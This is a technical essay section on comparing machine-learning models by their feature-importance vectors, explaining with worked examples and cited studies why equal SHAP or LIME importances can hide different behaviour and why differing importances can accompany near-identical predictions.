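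Severi's study is the only one of these that directly relates importance distance to behaviour on new inputs. It concerns attackers who want to fool a model that they can only query. They alter an image until a stand-in model misclassifies it, then send it to the target, and the attack succeeds if the target misclassifies it too. Severi found a strong negative correlation between the Zest distance from stand-in to target and the attack's success rate, and suggests that attackers could save queries by using the closest available model as the stand-in.

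The experiments used 13 classifiers for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Architecture may explain part of the correlation. *Bad Citrus* found that nine of the ten models belonging to an architecture family were closest, by cosine distance, to another model in their own family. If misleading images also transfer best within a family, distance and transfer success would be correlated even if the importance vectors added nothing to what an attacker could learn from the architecture's name. One could test this by checking whether, among pairs of models from different families, the closer pairs still share more mistakes.

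## How models with the same importances can behave differently

An importance vector doesn't determine a model's outputs, and many models with exactly the same vector behave differently. Misleading images transferred better between Severi's classifiers when the classifiers' importance vectors were close, but that can't hold for all models. How often matching vectors make a comparison misleading depends on the type of model and on how much detail the vectors keep.

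### How many models share a vector

An importance vector has too few numbers to pin down a flexible model. For the SHAP scores of a single prediction, the argument has three steps:

1. To explain a prediction from $d$ features, SHAP uses the expected output $v(S)$ for every subset $S$ of the features. There are $2^d$ subsets. If we measure outputs relative to the average, the value for the empty subset is zero, which leaves $2^d - 1$ values. A flexible model, such as a neural network, can in principle produce any combination of them. Game theorists call such a list of values a game.
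2. The Shapley formula turns the list into $d$ scores by multiplying the values by fixed weights and adding them up, so it is linear.
3. A linear formula that turns $2^d - 1$ free values into $d$ independent scores leaves $2^d - 1 - d$ independent ways to change the values without changing any score.

With 10 features there are 1,023 free values and 10 scores, so the values can vary along 1,013 dimensions without changing the scores. These dimensions make up the formula's null space. Kleinberg and Weiss state in *Equivalent N-Person Games and the Null Space of the Shapley Value* (1985) that two games have the same Shapley values exactly when their difference lies in this space.

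Béal, Rémila and Solal (2014), in *Veto players, the kernel of the Shapley value and its characterization*, build the whole null space from simple changes, one for each group of two or more features. With two features there is only one such change, which adds the same amount to the value of each feature alone. In the credit example that introduced the Shapley formula, the expected score was 50 with nothing known, 60 with only income known, 45 with only debt known and 65 with both, which gave income an importance of 15 points and debt 0. Adding 5 to each of the single-feature values changes them to 65 and 50. Income then adds 15 points and debt adds 0 whichever becomes known first, so the importances are still 15 and 0, even though the new model ignores this applicant's debt and the original model uses it.

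Computing other scores alongside SHAP is of limited help. In *What Semivalues Cannot See*, Fried (2026) considers all rules, including the Shapley rule, that average a feature's contributions with weights that depend only on how many other features are already present. For $n$ features, these rules together capture $n^2 - n + 1$ dimensions, which is 91 of the 1,023 dimensions when there are 10 features.

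Counting dimensions shows how much information could be lost, but the usual loss may be far smaller. Fried also finds that the same family of rules captures between 90% and 100% of classical problems, such as sharing airport landing fees or dividing a bankrupt's estate, compared with 8.9% of a random game.

Trained models can fall anywhere in this range. If a model only adds up separate effects of its features, as a linear model does, its SHAP scores for a prediction capture the whole game. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, measured how much different classifiers depend on combinations of features. Nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label a case by its most similar training cases, depended on them heavily, but were often less accurate than purely additive models, which don't use combinations at all. SHAP scores can therefore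 leave out much more for some types of model than for others, even on the same data.

### Three models with equal importances

Three small models show what a comparison of importance vectors can miss. Each uses two independent features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are equally likely to be −1 or +1. The first model outputs their sum, $x_1 + x_2$, the second outputs the negative of that sum, $-(x_1 + x_2)$, and the third outputs twice their product, $2x_1x_2$. Each cell gives the output, followed by the SHAP scores of the two features.

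| $x_1$, $x_2$ | Sum | Reversed sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −1 | −2 (−1, −1) | 2 (1, 1) | 2 (1, 1) |
| −1, 1 | 0 (−1, 1) | 0 (1, −1) | −2 (−1, −1) |
| 1, −1 | 0 (1, −1) | 0 (−1, 1) | −2 (−1, −1) |
| 1, 1 | 2 (1, 1) | −2 (−1, −1) | 2 (1, 1) |
| Average absolute scores | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

For the product, the expected output is zero when only one feature is known, because the other feature is equally likely to make the product positive or negative. The feature that comes second therefore accounts for the whole output. Each feature comes second in half of the orders, so each gets half of $2x_1x_2$.

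The three global vectors are identical, so every distance measure gives a distance of zero between the models. But the reversed sum's output is the opposite of the sum's at every input, and the product's outputs are uncorrelated with the sum's. Averaging the signed scores doesn't separate the models either, because all three then get (0, 0).

A good model and its reverse can't both be accurate on the same task, so requiring accuracy rules out the reversed sum, but it doesn't always separate the sum from the product. Suppose the true outcome is $x_1 + x_2 + 1.5x_1x_2$. The sum and the product then both have a mean squared error of 2.25, compared with 4.25 for always predicting the average. A model that included all three terms would make no errors, so if the class contains that model, a Rashomon set with a small tolerance would exclude both the sum and the product. In general, two models that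 both predict a numerical outcome almost perfectly must have similar outputs on the data used to test them, though not necessarily elsewhere.

The reversed sum shares the sum's vector because absolute values discard direction. The product shares it because SHAP divides joint effects among the features involved. Bordt and von Luxburg write the score as

$$\phi_i = f_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j} f_{ij} + \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j<k} f_{ijk} + \dots$$

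where $f_i$ is the part of the output that depends on feature $i$ alone, $f_{ij}$ is the part due to features $i$ and $j$ acting together, and so on. The sums run over the other features. A score of 1 can come entirely from $f_i$, entirely from joint effects, or from a mixture, and a score of 0 can come from joint effects that cancel.

*Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of cancellation that involves discrimination. An imaginary university admits an applicant if $g + d - 2gd$ is above zero, where $g$ is −1 for men and 1 for women, and $d$ is −1 or 1 depending on the department. A woman who applies to department 1 gets an output of 0 and is rejected, while a man who applies there gets an output of 2 and is admitted. Yet if both features average zero, the woman's SHAP scores for gender and department are both 0. Her gender adds 1 to the expected output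 when the department is unknown and subtracts 1 when it is known. A model that outputs 0 for everyone, and so rejects all applicants, gives her the same output and the same two scores.

Importance scores can also hide the shape of an effect, even without interactions or reversed signs. Suppose applicants' incomes range evenly from 0 to $100,000. One credit model adds 0.4 points for every $1,000 of income. Another adds 20 points if income is above $50,000 and nothing otherwise. The average absolute SHAP score of income is 10 in both models, but they respond differently to a raise:

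| Change in income | Straight-line model | Threshold model |
|---|---|---|
| $48,000 to $52,000 | +1.6 points | +20 points |
| $60,000 to $90,000 | +12 points | 0 points |

Even if two models give income the same score, a raise could affect their predictions differently. Comparing scores for different features is even less safe. *Shapley in Context* (2026) concludes that one can't generally compare the Shapley score of one feature in one model with that of a different feature in another model.

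### Signed scores for each input

Joining the signed local vectors instead of averaging them keeps more of the information that these examples discard. The joined vectors distinguish the sum, the reversed sum and the product if the probe set includes enough of the four inputs. If it contained only (1, 1), the sum and the product would still look identical.

Identical joined SHAP vectors also guarantee that two models' outputs on the probe inputs differ only by a constant, the difference between their average outputs on the background data. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) proves that the sum property behind this guarantee also holds for models with several outputs.

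If two models' local vectors at an input are close but not identical, their outputs there, after we subtract each model's average, differ by at most the Manhattan distance between the vectors. Euclidean distance gives a weaker bound. If the importances of 100 features each differ by 0.1 in the same direction, the Euclidean distance is 1, but these outputs differ by 10.

Two models whose outputs differ only by a constant have identical SHAP vectors, but their predictions can be far apart. If one credit model's log-odds of repayment are 2 lower than another's for every applicant, an applicant with a predicted 73% chance of repaying under the second model has only a 27% chance under the first.

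A cosine similarity of 1 guarantees even less, because it means only that one vector is a positive multiple of the other. Suppose both models have average log-odds of zero, but one has scores ten times as large. For the same applicant, the log-odds might be 4 in one model and 0.4 in the other, or probabilities of 98% and 60%. The multiple can also differ between inputs if each input's scores are normalised separately. Recording each model's average output and the lengths of its vectors before normalising would restore the missing information.

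Even so, the guarantee adds little to a direct comparison, since anyone who can compute the scores can also run both models on the probe inputs and compare the outputs. SHAP does add some information about mixed inputs, such as one applicant's income combined with another's debt, because the explainer runs the model on these too.

Comparing feature-importance vectors can't reveal how models differ on inputs that the explainer never tries. Suppose two credit models are identical except that one adds 10 points when $x_3 = 1$, where $x_3$ marks a new type of loan. If $x_3$ is 0 for every probe applicant and every background row, it is also 0 in every input that SHAP constructs from them. The two models return the same output on all these inputs, so their SHAP vectors are identical. Adding more probe applicants with the old types of loan wouldn't reveal the difference.

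Permutation importance fails here too, because shuffling a column of zeros changes nothing. Gradients can reveal the difference, depending on how the model computes the extra points. If a network computes them as $10x_3$, its gradient for $x_3$ is 10 even when $x_3$ is 0. But if the model adds the points only when $x_3$ exceeds 0.5, the gradient at 0 is zero and doesn't reveal the difference.

Adding a few examples of the new loan may not be enough. If 1 in 100 background rows has $x_3 = 1$, the extra points give $x_3$ a score of −0.1 for every applicant with an old type of loan, which is easy to mistake for sampling noise. For a probe applicant with the new loan, $x_3$ would get a score of 9.9.

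The hidden loan rule works like the backdoors in the study of outsourced training. The Zest distance could detect those backdoors without access to the triggers, presumably because the tampering also changed how the models responded to ordinary images. A model like the loan model has no such side effects. People can also deliberately build models that mislead explainers.

### What the scores can't reveal about nearby inputs

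The loan rule affects inputs unlike any in the probe set. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, prove that importance scores can also fail to reveal what a model does close to the input they explain. Their result covers explainers with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the output minus the average or baseline output.
- **Linearity:** the scores for a sum of models are the sums of the models' scores.

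SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear. Suppose someone uses only one applicant's importance scores to guess how the model would respond to a change, such as whether a higher income would raise the applicant's credit score. If the model can be any member of a moderately flexible class, no method of guessing from the importance scores is certain to do better than random guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues extend this result to judging whether a model relies on an irrelevant feature and to advising people how to get a different decision.

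For an applicant who earns $75,000, income has a SHAP score of 10 in both income models. The straight-line model gives 30 points against an average of 20, and the threshold model gives 20 against an average of 10. A raise to $90,000 would add 6 points in the straight-line model and none in the threshold model. A third curve could give 30 points at $75,000, fall as income rises from there, and average 20 over all applicants. Its score would also be 10, but a raise would reduce the applicant's points. The score fixes only the curve's height at $75,000 relative to its average, so the curve can slope either way there if changes elsewhere keep the average the same.

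This construction works only if the class of models is flexible enough for a model to change its predictions in one region and compensate in another, which neural networks can easily do. The background data must also include inputs outside the neighbourhood in question, because the compensation has to happen there.

Several methods still work despite the theorem. If a model is known to be linear, its SHAP scores determine the coefficient of every feature whose value differs from the background average. Gradients correctly describe the effect of very small changes. One can also run the model on changed inputs, for example by entering an income of $90,000 for the applicant above and reading the new score. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that repeated runs of this kind can outperform more complicated attribution methods once the question is clear.

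The result also concerns the worst case and scores for a single input. SHAP scores for applicants at many income levels would trace out the curve, so the model could behave unexpectedly only between or beyond those levels. A trained model might also rarely have the complicated shapes that the proof uses. However, *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that standard attributions can fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It proposes scoring groups of features together. In the product model, scoring $x_1$ and $x_2$ as one group would give the group the whole output, but this requires knowing which features belong together.

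### Shapley residuals

Kumar and colleagues take a different approach, which keeps the SHAP scores and measures what they leave out. They compare two models:

$$f(x) = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 \qquad g(x) = x_1 + 2x_2x_3$$

Both models output 3 at the input (1, 1, 1). If the features are independent and average zero, each feature has a SHAP score of 1 in both models at that input. Raising $x_2$ from 1 to 2 adds 1 to the output of $f$ but 2 to the output of $g$.

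The difference shows in the individual contributions that SHAP averages. In $f$, revealing $x_2$ always adds 1 to the expected output. In $g$, it adds nothing if $x_3$ is still unknown and 2 if $x_3$ is known. A Shapley residual measures this kind of variation. To define it, picture each subset of features as a corner of a cube, with an edge between any two subsets that differ by one feature. Then:

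1. For feature $i$, write on each edge where $i$ enters the subset how much it changes the expected output, and write 0 on all other edges. Call this list $\nabla_i v$.
2. Find the game $v_i$ whose differences along the edges, $\nabla v_i$, come closest to that list in total squared error. The value of $v_i$ for the full set of features is the Shapley score of feature $i$.
3. The residual is what remains: $r_i = \nabla_i v - \nabla v_i$.

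The residual is zero exactly when the feature contributes the same amount to every subset. In $g$, it is zero for $x_1$ and non-zero for $x_2$ and $x_3$. A set of features also has a residual, which is the sum of the residuals of its members. This sum is zero for the set of $x_2$ and $x_3$, which shows that they interact only with each other.

Kumar and colleagues found a case of cancellation in a decision tree trained to predict whether an office was occupied from the light level and the hour. The tree was very accurate, with an AUC of 0.991. For a light level of 320 at hour 10, the expected probabilities of occupancy were:

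| What is known | Expected probability |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24% |
| Light only | 40% |
| Hour only | 25% |
| Both | 1% |

Revealing the light level raises the probability by 16 points if the hour is unknown and lowers it by 24 points, from 25% to 1%, if the hour is known. The average is −4 points, so light looks unimportant despite its large effect in both cases. A large residual is a sign that the low score is misleading in this way.

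Comparing residuals would distinguish the sum from the product in the earlier example, since the sum's residuals are zero. Distinguishing the sum from the reversed sum would also require the signed scores, because neither has interactions.

The residuals also depend on how SHAP treats absent features. If it uses conditional expectations, correlated features produce residuals even in a linear model. For example, if two features each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5, the model $x_1 + 3x_2$ has scores of 1.5 and 2.5 at the input (1, 1) instead of 1 and 3, and the residuals aren't zero. To detect interactions in the models themselves, one should fill in absent features from background data independently of the known ones.

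The main drawback is that computing exact residuals requires the expected output for every subset of features, which Kumar and colleagues consider practical for at most 20 to 30 features. With that many features, the vectors already have between a million and a billion entries. The researchers summarise each residual by its length, which is much easier to read but no longer shows which features interact.

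### Interaction scores and effect curves

Interaction scores measure joint effects separately instead of dividing them among single features. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) notes that individual Shapley values can't show whether features reinforce each other or are redundant. SHAP interaction values add a score for each pair of features. In the example with three models, the sum has the main effects $x_1$ and $x_2$ and no interaction, while the product has no main effects and an interaction of $2x_1x_2$. Keeping the signs also distinguishes the reversed sum from the original sum.

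Scores for pairs of features are enough if the model contains no interactions among three or more features. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that scores for groups of up to $n$ features recover the parts of any model whose interactions involve at most $n$ features, if one fills in absent features from background data independently of the known ones. The numbers grow quickly for models with larger interactions, as the table shows for 10 features. Its last column uses Fried's formula.

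| Largest group scored | Scores per input from one method | Dimensions, out of 1,023, captured by all methods of this kind together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 feature | 10 | 91 |
| 2 features | 55 | 336 |
| 3 features | 175 | 711 |
| 4 features | 385 | 981 |
| 5 features | 637 | 1,023 |

Bensmail's 1,000 genes would have 499,500 pairs. Computing the scores can also take many operations. *TT-FSI* (2026), which proposes a faster algorithm for one such method, reports that the standard calculation takes around $d^\ell \cdot 2^d$ operations for $d$ features and groups of up to $\ell$ features. With 20 features and only pairs, that is about 420 million operations for each explained input. Tree ensembles are an exception, because software can compute their pairwise SHAP interaction values exactly without checking every subset of features.

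Interactions among many features are also hard to estimate. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this on checkerboard functions, whose output depends on several features jointly but on none of them alone. They could estimate a three-feature interaction precisely with enough samples. They could detect a seven-feature interaction but not measure it precisely, even with a million samples. Too few samples also produced false effects for smaller groups of features. Such errors could look like real differences between models.

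*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) points out that a negative interaction score doesn't show whether two features substitute for each other or one switches the other off. Suppose a high income or a guarantor adds 10 points to a credit score, but having both adds no more than having one. The interaction is then −10. Now suppose a high income adds 10 points unless the applicant has a recent default, and a default has no other effect. The interaction between income and default is also −10. The two cases differ in what each feature does alone, so one should report those individual effects together with the interaction.

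Effect curves show how a model's output changes with a feature, which a single importance score does not. To compute a partial dependence curve for income, one sets every applicant's income to the same value, averages the model's outputs, and repeats this for a range of values. The curve would distinguish the straight-line credit model from the threshold model. To compare two models, one can compute their curves with the same applicants and income levels, then measure the gap between the curves.

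Partial dependence curves can also miss interactions. For the product model, each feature's curve is flat at zero, because averaging over the other feature cancels the effect. A two-feature partial dependence surface shows the interaction. Friedman's H-statistic, which *How do features act in an individual prediction?* describes, measures the share of the surface's variance that the two separate curves can't explain. It is 1 for the product and 0 for the sum.

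Another option is to plot a feature's SHAP scores against its values for many inputs. If the model has no interactions, the points lie on a single curve. Bordt and von Luxburg checked this with an additive model of travel data, and the SHAP scores fell almost exactly on the model's true curve. If there are interactions, the points scatter. In the product model, some inputs with $x_1 = 1$ have a score of +1 for that feature and others have −1. The scatter shows that the score also depends on another feature, but not which one.

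Curves for 10 features, with 20 values each and 1,000 applicants, take 200,000 runs of each model. Surfaces for all 45 pairs of features, with 400 combinations of values each, take 18 million runs, so it makes sense to compute single-feature curves for every model and surfaces only for pairs that matter to the decision or have large interaction scores. Neither the curves nor the surfaces would have revealed the hidden loan rule unless the chosen values included $x_3 = 1$.

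### Policies that share rules but choose different actions

Rules extracted from a model can be as incomplete as importance scores. In *Auditability Is Not One Property*, Liu (2026) trained eight small neural networks to play CartPole, a standard test in which the player pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The networks had the same design but different random seeds. Liu divided each of the game's four measurements into four ranges, giving 256 possible situations, and extracted rules such as "in this situation, push left" from the networks' training logs.

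Two of the networks had similar rule sets, with a Jaccard similarity of 0.58, and the rules recommended the same action in all 77 situations that both sets covered. Liu then gave both networks 10,000 new states of the game, half from each network's own runs. The networks chose the same action in only 51.4% of these states, about what coin tosses would produce.

Liu suggests that the situations may be too coarse. A rule covers every state in its situation, but the networks respond to exact positions and speeds, so two networks can share a rule and still disagree about most of the states it covers. The choice of states also mattered. In the 5,000 states from one network's runs, that network pushed in each direction about half the time, while the other pushed in one direction in 4,994 of them.

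The two networks also differed greatly in performance. In a separate evaluation, one reached the maximum score of 500, while the other averaged 131, the worst of the eight. A network that keeps the pole up and one that soon lets it fall would be expected to disagree somewhat. The rules may also partly describe how the networks acted earlier in training, before they settled on their final behaviour.

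One pair of networks shows that two networks can have substantial rule overlap but almost no agreement beyond chance. A single pair can't establish Liu's broader conclusion that rule overlap carries no information about whether two networks act alike. Measuring agreement for all 28 pairs of the eight networks would show whether pairs with more rules in common also choose the same action more often.

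## How models that behave alike can have different importances

A large distance between importance vectors can also mislead, because models with very different vectors sometimes give the same outputs. This happens most easily when several features carry the same information, because a model can then use any one of them, or a mixture, without changing its predictions on real data.

### Two features that are always equal

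Suppose a bank asks applicants for their income and also reads it off their payslips, and the two figures always match in its past data. One model uses only the stated income, and another applies the same formula to the payslip income, so they give the same output for every applicant in the data. But if each feature's importance reflects only its own effect on the output, the models' importance vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The cosine distance between these vectors is 1, the same as for two unrelated models that use different features.

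Models that mix the two features can be even further apart. If $x_1$ is the stated income and $x_2$ the payslip income, every model of the form $a x_1 + (1-a)x_2$ gives the same outputs on this data, and its importance vector is $(a, 1-a)$. With $a = -1$ the vector is (−1, 2), at cosine distance 1.45 from (1, 0).

The distance between the importance vectors is misleading if we only compare the models on the bank's past data, where they behave alike. But suppose the bank moves its applications online and people start to overstate their income. The first model's scores then rise and the second model's don't. The distance correctly indicated that the models' scores would differ if the two features stopped being correlated, or if somebody changed one feature without the other.

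The distance between two models' importance vectors doesn't show how likely the features they rely on are to diverge. Stated income and payslip income come from different sources, so they could easily diverge. But the same software might compute monthly and annual income from one number, in which case only a software error could make them diverge. The distance seems worth taking seriously in the first case and mostly harmless in the second.

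### Filling in absent features

The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) come from an explainer that fills in absent features independently of the known ones. It pairs one applicant's stated income with another applicant's payslip, which creates applicants whose two incomes differ. The data contain no such applicants, and the two models give them different outputs.

Conditional replacement uses only values that occur together with the known ones. Either income then determines the other, and therefore the output of both models. Whichever income is revealed first gets all the credit, and each comes first in half of the orders. Both models therefore have the vector (½, ½), and the distance between their vectors is 0.

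Real features are rarely exact copies of each other. The table compares the models $x_1$ and $x_2$ at the input (1, 1). Both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The typical gap is the root mean square difference between the two models' outputs on real data.

| Correlation of the features | Typical gap between outputs | Cosine distance, independent replacement | Cosine distance, conditional replacement |
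|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 1.41 | 1 | 1 |

With conditional replacement, the distance grows as the models' outputs on real data diverge, but with independent replacement it stays at 1 because it depends only on which feature each model uses.

Conditional replacement gives half the importance to a feature that the model never uses, which is a problem for an auditor who wants to know whether a credit model uses the applicant's sex. The conditional score for sex could be well above zero merely because sex is correlated with something else in the data. Independent replacement would give a score of exactly zero if the model ignores sex.

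Fisher and colleagues describe a conditional version of permutation importance, which measures how much a model relies on information in a feature that the other features don't contain. Payslip income and stated income contain the same information, so by this measure neither feature matters to either model. The two vectors are again identical, but they no longer show that income matters.

In a small test, *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* found no sign that conditional scores are noisier, even though the explainer has to estimate how the features depend on one another. The researchers explained two neural networks for predicting diabetes five times each, with different random seeds. Two runs on the same patient had the same top three features in 83.9% of comparisons with conditional replacement and 77.0% with independent replacement. However, the two estimators used different amounts of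 sampling, so the gap may not be due to the conditioning.

### Ten thousand cancer classifiers

The 10,000 tumour classifiers in the October 2026 version of Bensmail's study show how much importances can vary while accuracy hardly changes. Bensmail reports the inverse of each model's penalty strength, *C*, which ranged from 0.001 (a very strong penalty) to 1,000 (almost none). A logistic regression with this kind of penalty has a single best solution for given data, so any difference between two models trained on the same split of the patients comes from *C*.

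Average accuracy was 98.38%. Models with strong penalties were 0.21 percentage points more accurate than models with weak ones, a gap that appeared in 96 of the 100 splits. Their most important genes differed much more. When Bensmail averaged the LIME vectors at each end of the penalty range and took the top 50 genes, the two lists shared about 34.

The gene HMGCS2 was among the top 50 in 73 of the 100 splits for the strong-penalty models, and in none for the weak-penalty models. The gene CCK was among the top 50 in 2 splits for the strong-penalty models and 87 for the weak-penalty models. A biologist who trained one of these models and followed up its top genes could therefore study HMGCS2 or miss it, depending on the penalty strength, which barely affects accuracy.

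The change was gradual, and most of it happened between *C* = 0.01 and *C* = 1. The vectors stayed fairly similar throughout, with an average cosine similarity of 0.83 between the strong-penalty and weak-penalty groups. Bensmail therefore describes a continuous range whose ends differ, rather than two separate kinds of model.

Strong-penalty and weak-penalty models also gave the same label in 98.97% of cases, and their predicted probabilities differed by only 0.025 on average. When Bensmail clustered the models by their predicted probabilities, the clusters didn't match the groups found from the importance vectors.

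The 98.97% agreement is partly due to the models' accuracy, since two models that are each wrong in about 1.6% of cases can't disagree in more than about 3.2%. These disagreed in 1.03%, so they shared roughly two thirds of their errors. Bensmail also computed the importances on borderline patients, for whom the models may well agree less often. So the models behave very much alike on typical patients, but they aren't interchangeable.

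### Why the penalty changes the genes

Correlated features are a likely explanation. The penalty adds up the squared weights, so it is smaller when the weight is spread over several similar features. Giving two duplicates a weight of 0.5 each results in a penalty of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, while giving one of them a weight of 1 results in a penalty of 1.

Suppose an outcome depends only on $x_1$, plus noise, but $x_2$ has a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$. A linear regression with almost no penalty learns weights close to (1, 0). As the penalty grows, both weights shrink and their ratio approaches 1 to 0.9. The cosine similarity between (1, 0) and (1, 0.9) is only 0.74, but the two models' outputs have a correlation of 0.98. If the predicted class depends only on whether the output is above zero, the overall shrinking doesn't change it.

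Bensmail tested this explanation in two ways. The first used artificial data in which two features were copies of one useful signal and the other 18 were noise. Clustering split the models from 50 training runs into five groups, which gave the first copy 98%, 74%, 49%, 32% and 5% of the importance. These groups are probably slices of a continuous range, since any division of importance between the copies works equally well. When the data had two independent features that were both necessary, all the models formed one group.

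In the second test, Bensmail replaced the real genes with 50 or 100 principal components, which are uncorrelated combinations of those genes. The average cosine similarity between models rose from 0.932 to about 0.99, and accuracy stayed within 0.4 percentage points. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the compression also discarded most of the detail in the data and left far fewer features whose importances could differ. Bensmail notes that a decisive test would remove the correlations while keeping the 1,000 genes and the penalty, but nobody has yet run that test on this data.

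### What happens when researchers average the importances

Many researchers train models with several penalty strengths, average the importance vectors, and report the top features. Bensmail simulated this practice with 50 imaginary researchers. Each drew ten splits, took models at ten values of *C* between 0.01 and 10 for each split, averaged the 100 vectors, and reported the top 50 genes.

HMGCS2 appeared in none of the 50 reports. Only one of the ten values of *C* fell in the range where the gene was reliably important, so the other nine dominated the average. The gene's median rank in the averaged vector was 113.

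On average, 41 of the 50 genes in a report were also in the top 50 of a single one of the averaged models, so the reports weren't meaningless. But the grid (the set of *C* values) largely determined which model that was. Bensmail moved a ten-point grid of fixed width along the range and repeated the simulation at seven positions, four of which are in the table. The last two columns show how many of the genes found reliably at only one end of the range appeared in the report.

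| Centre of the grid (*C*) | *C* of the closest single model | Strong-penalty genes reported (of 11) | Weak-penalty genes reported (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0015 | 86% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.0071 | 43% | 59% |
| 1 | 0.033 | 19% | 100% |
| 10 | 3.3 | 16% | 100% |

Across all 350 simulated researchers, the rank correlation between the centre of the grid and the *C* of the closest model was 0.92. Bensmail then asked which ten genes a researcher would choose for follow-up experiments after setting aside the 25 genes that all the models shared. The lists from grids centred at 0.01 and 10 shared just 2.4 genes on average, although the models' average accuracies differed by only 0.06 percentage points.

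The averaged list can also describe a combination that no model uses. For 43 of the 50 researchers with the original grid, the report covered the genes typical of both ends more fully than any of the 100 models it was based on. In those cases, the accuracy of the models is not evidence for the combination.

Some researchers instead keep the genes that recur in most of their models. With a threshold of 70%, this produced a list of about 24 genes, and at least one model had all of them in its top 50. But the list contained none of the 11 strong-penalty genes. Lowering the threshold to 30% recovered 46% of them, but no single model had every gene on the resulting list in its top 50.

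These results depend partly on averaging signed scores. Averages of absolute values might retain different genes.

### A reversed minority

A high average similarity can also hide a few models whose importance vectors point the opposite way from the rest. Among Bensmail's neural networks, 100 for each of 100 splits, the average cosine similarity between SHAP vectors was 0.857. But 95 of the splits contained at least one pair with a negative similarity, and the most dissimilar pair had a similarity of −0.958. In most splits, a clustering step separated a small group of networks with reversed vectors, about three on average.

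The average similarity can be high even when a few networks are reversed. Among 100 networks there are 4,950 pairs, and if three networks are reversed, only 291 pairs combine a reversed network with a normal one. If those pairs have a similarity of −0.97 and all the others 0.97, the average is 0.86, the same as if every pair had a similarity of 0.86 and no network were reversed. The lowest similarity, or a histogram of all of them, distinguishes the two cases.

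The reversed networks were as accurate as the rest, to within 0.1 percentage points, so they can't have given opposite predictions. Their SHAP vectors were probably reversed because Bensmail explained a class score rather than the predicted probability. Each network produces one score per class, and the probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Suppose one network gives scores of *s* for tumour and 0 for normal tissue, and another gives −*s* and −2*s*. The difference is *s* in both, so their probabilities are identical, but their SHAP vectors for the tumour score are exact opposites.

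Bensmail's SHAP vectors explained the score for one class, while the LIME vectors explained the probability and formed a single group in all 100 splits. If the part common to both class scores causes the reversal, the distance between the SHAP vectors doesn't reflect any difference in behavior, because the models would make the same predictions for any input, unlike the two income models. Explaining the difference between the two scores would test this, since the common part cancels.

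### Importance across the Rashomon set

If equally good models can divide importance differently, one can study the whole Rashomon set instead of a single member. Fisher and colleagues' range of reliance for each feature is the simplest way to do this. For a linear model with squared error, they show that the reliance on feature 1 is

$$MR_1 = 1 + \frac{2}{e}\bigl[\operatorname{Cov}(Y,X_1)\,\beta_1 - \beta_2\operatorname{Cov}(X_2,X_1)\,\beta_1\bigr]$$

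where *Y* is the outcome, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are the weights of the two features and *e* is the model's ordinary error. Take the two duplicate incomes again, and suppose the outcome is income plus noise, both with variance 1. The models $a x_1 + (1-a)x_2$ all have an error of 1, and the formula gives reliances of $1 + 2a^2$ on stated income and $1 + 2(1-a)^2$ on payslip income:

| Share of weight on stated income (*a*) | Reliance on stated income | Reliance on payslip income |
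|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 |

If *a* can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, reliance ranges from 1 to 3 for both features. If *a* can be any number, reliance has no upper limit. For example, $a = 3$ gives a reliance of 19 with the same error. The range for duplicated features therefore depends heavily on which models we include.

Fisher and colleagues applied their method to COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts have used to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Because the formula is secret, they couldn't measure its reliance on race or sex directly. A single model that imitates COMPAS could match its scores while relying on different features, so they computed the range of reliance across many models that predict the scores well. They concluded that race, sex and their possible proxies are probably not the dominant factors in COMPAS. This conclusion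 assumes that at least one of those models relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does.

Separate ranges don't show how the features trade off. In the example, both ranges run from 1 to 3, but no model with *a* between 0 and 1 has a reliance of 1 on both incomes, or 3 on both. Dong and Rudin's *Variable Importance Clouds* captures the trade-off by keeping the whole importance vector of every good model. These vectors are the points that make up the cloud. When the cloud is plotted for two features, a downward slope means that one feature can replace the other, and an upward slope means that models rely on both together or on neither.

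Correlation isn't necessary for importances to vary. For linear models with uncorrelated features of variance 1 and no penalty, Dong and Rudin prove that the cloud is an ellipsoid. If $c_j$ is the covariance of feature *j* with the outcome, $L^*$ the lowest possible error and $\epsilon$ the tolerance as a share of that error, the importance of feature *j* lies within

$$2c_j^2 \pm 2c_j\sqrt{\epsilon L^*}$$

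Importance here is the increase in error after scrambling a feature, not the ratio of the two errors. Suppose the outcome has variance 1 and its covariances with two features are 0.6 and 0.4. The lowest error is then 1 − 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.48. Among models with error within 5% of that minimum, the first feature's importance ranges from 0.53 to 0.91 and the second's from 0.20 to 0.44. The importances vary considerably, but all these models rank the first feature higher.

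In *Partial order in chaos*, Laberge and colleagues (2023) propose reporting such rankings, which hold for every good model. According to Bensmail, they keep only the importance statements on which all models within a tolerance agree. The result is a partial order, in which some pairs of features have no ranking. This approach is cautious, and duplicate features can make it too cautious. If a third feature has a small, steady importance, some good models rank stated income below it and others rank payslip income below it. The partial order would then place neither income feature above the third feature, even though every good model relies mostly on income. Treating the two income features as one group would fix this.

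Ning, Ong and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley variable importance clouds for interpretable machine learning*, instead pool Shapley-based importances over the good models to avoid overstating a feature that matters mainly in the final model. Pooling has the same weakness as Bensmail's averages if the result depends on which good models the researcher happened to include.

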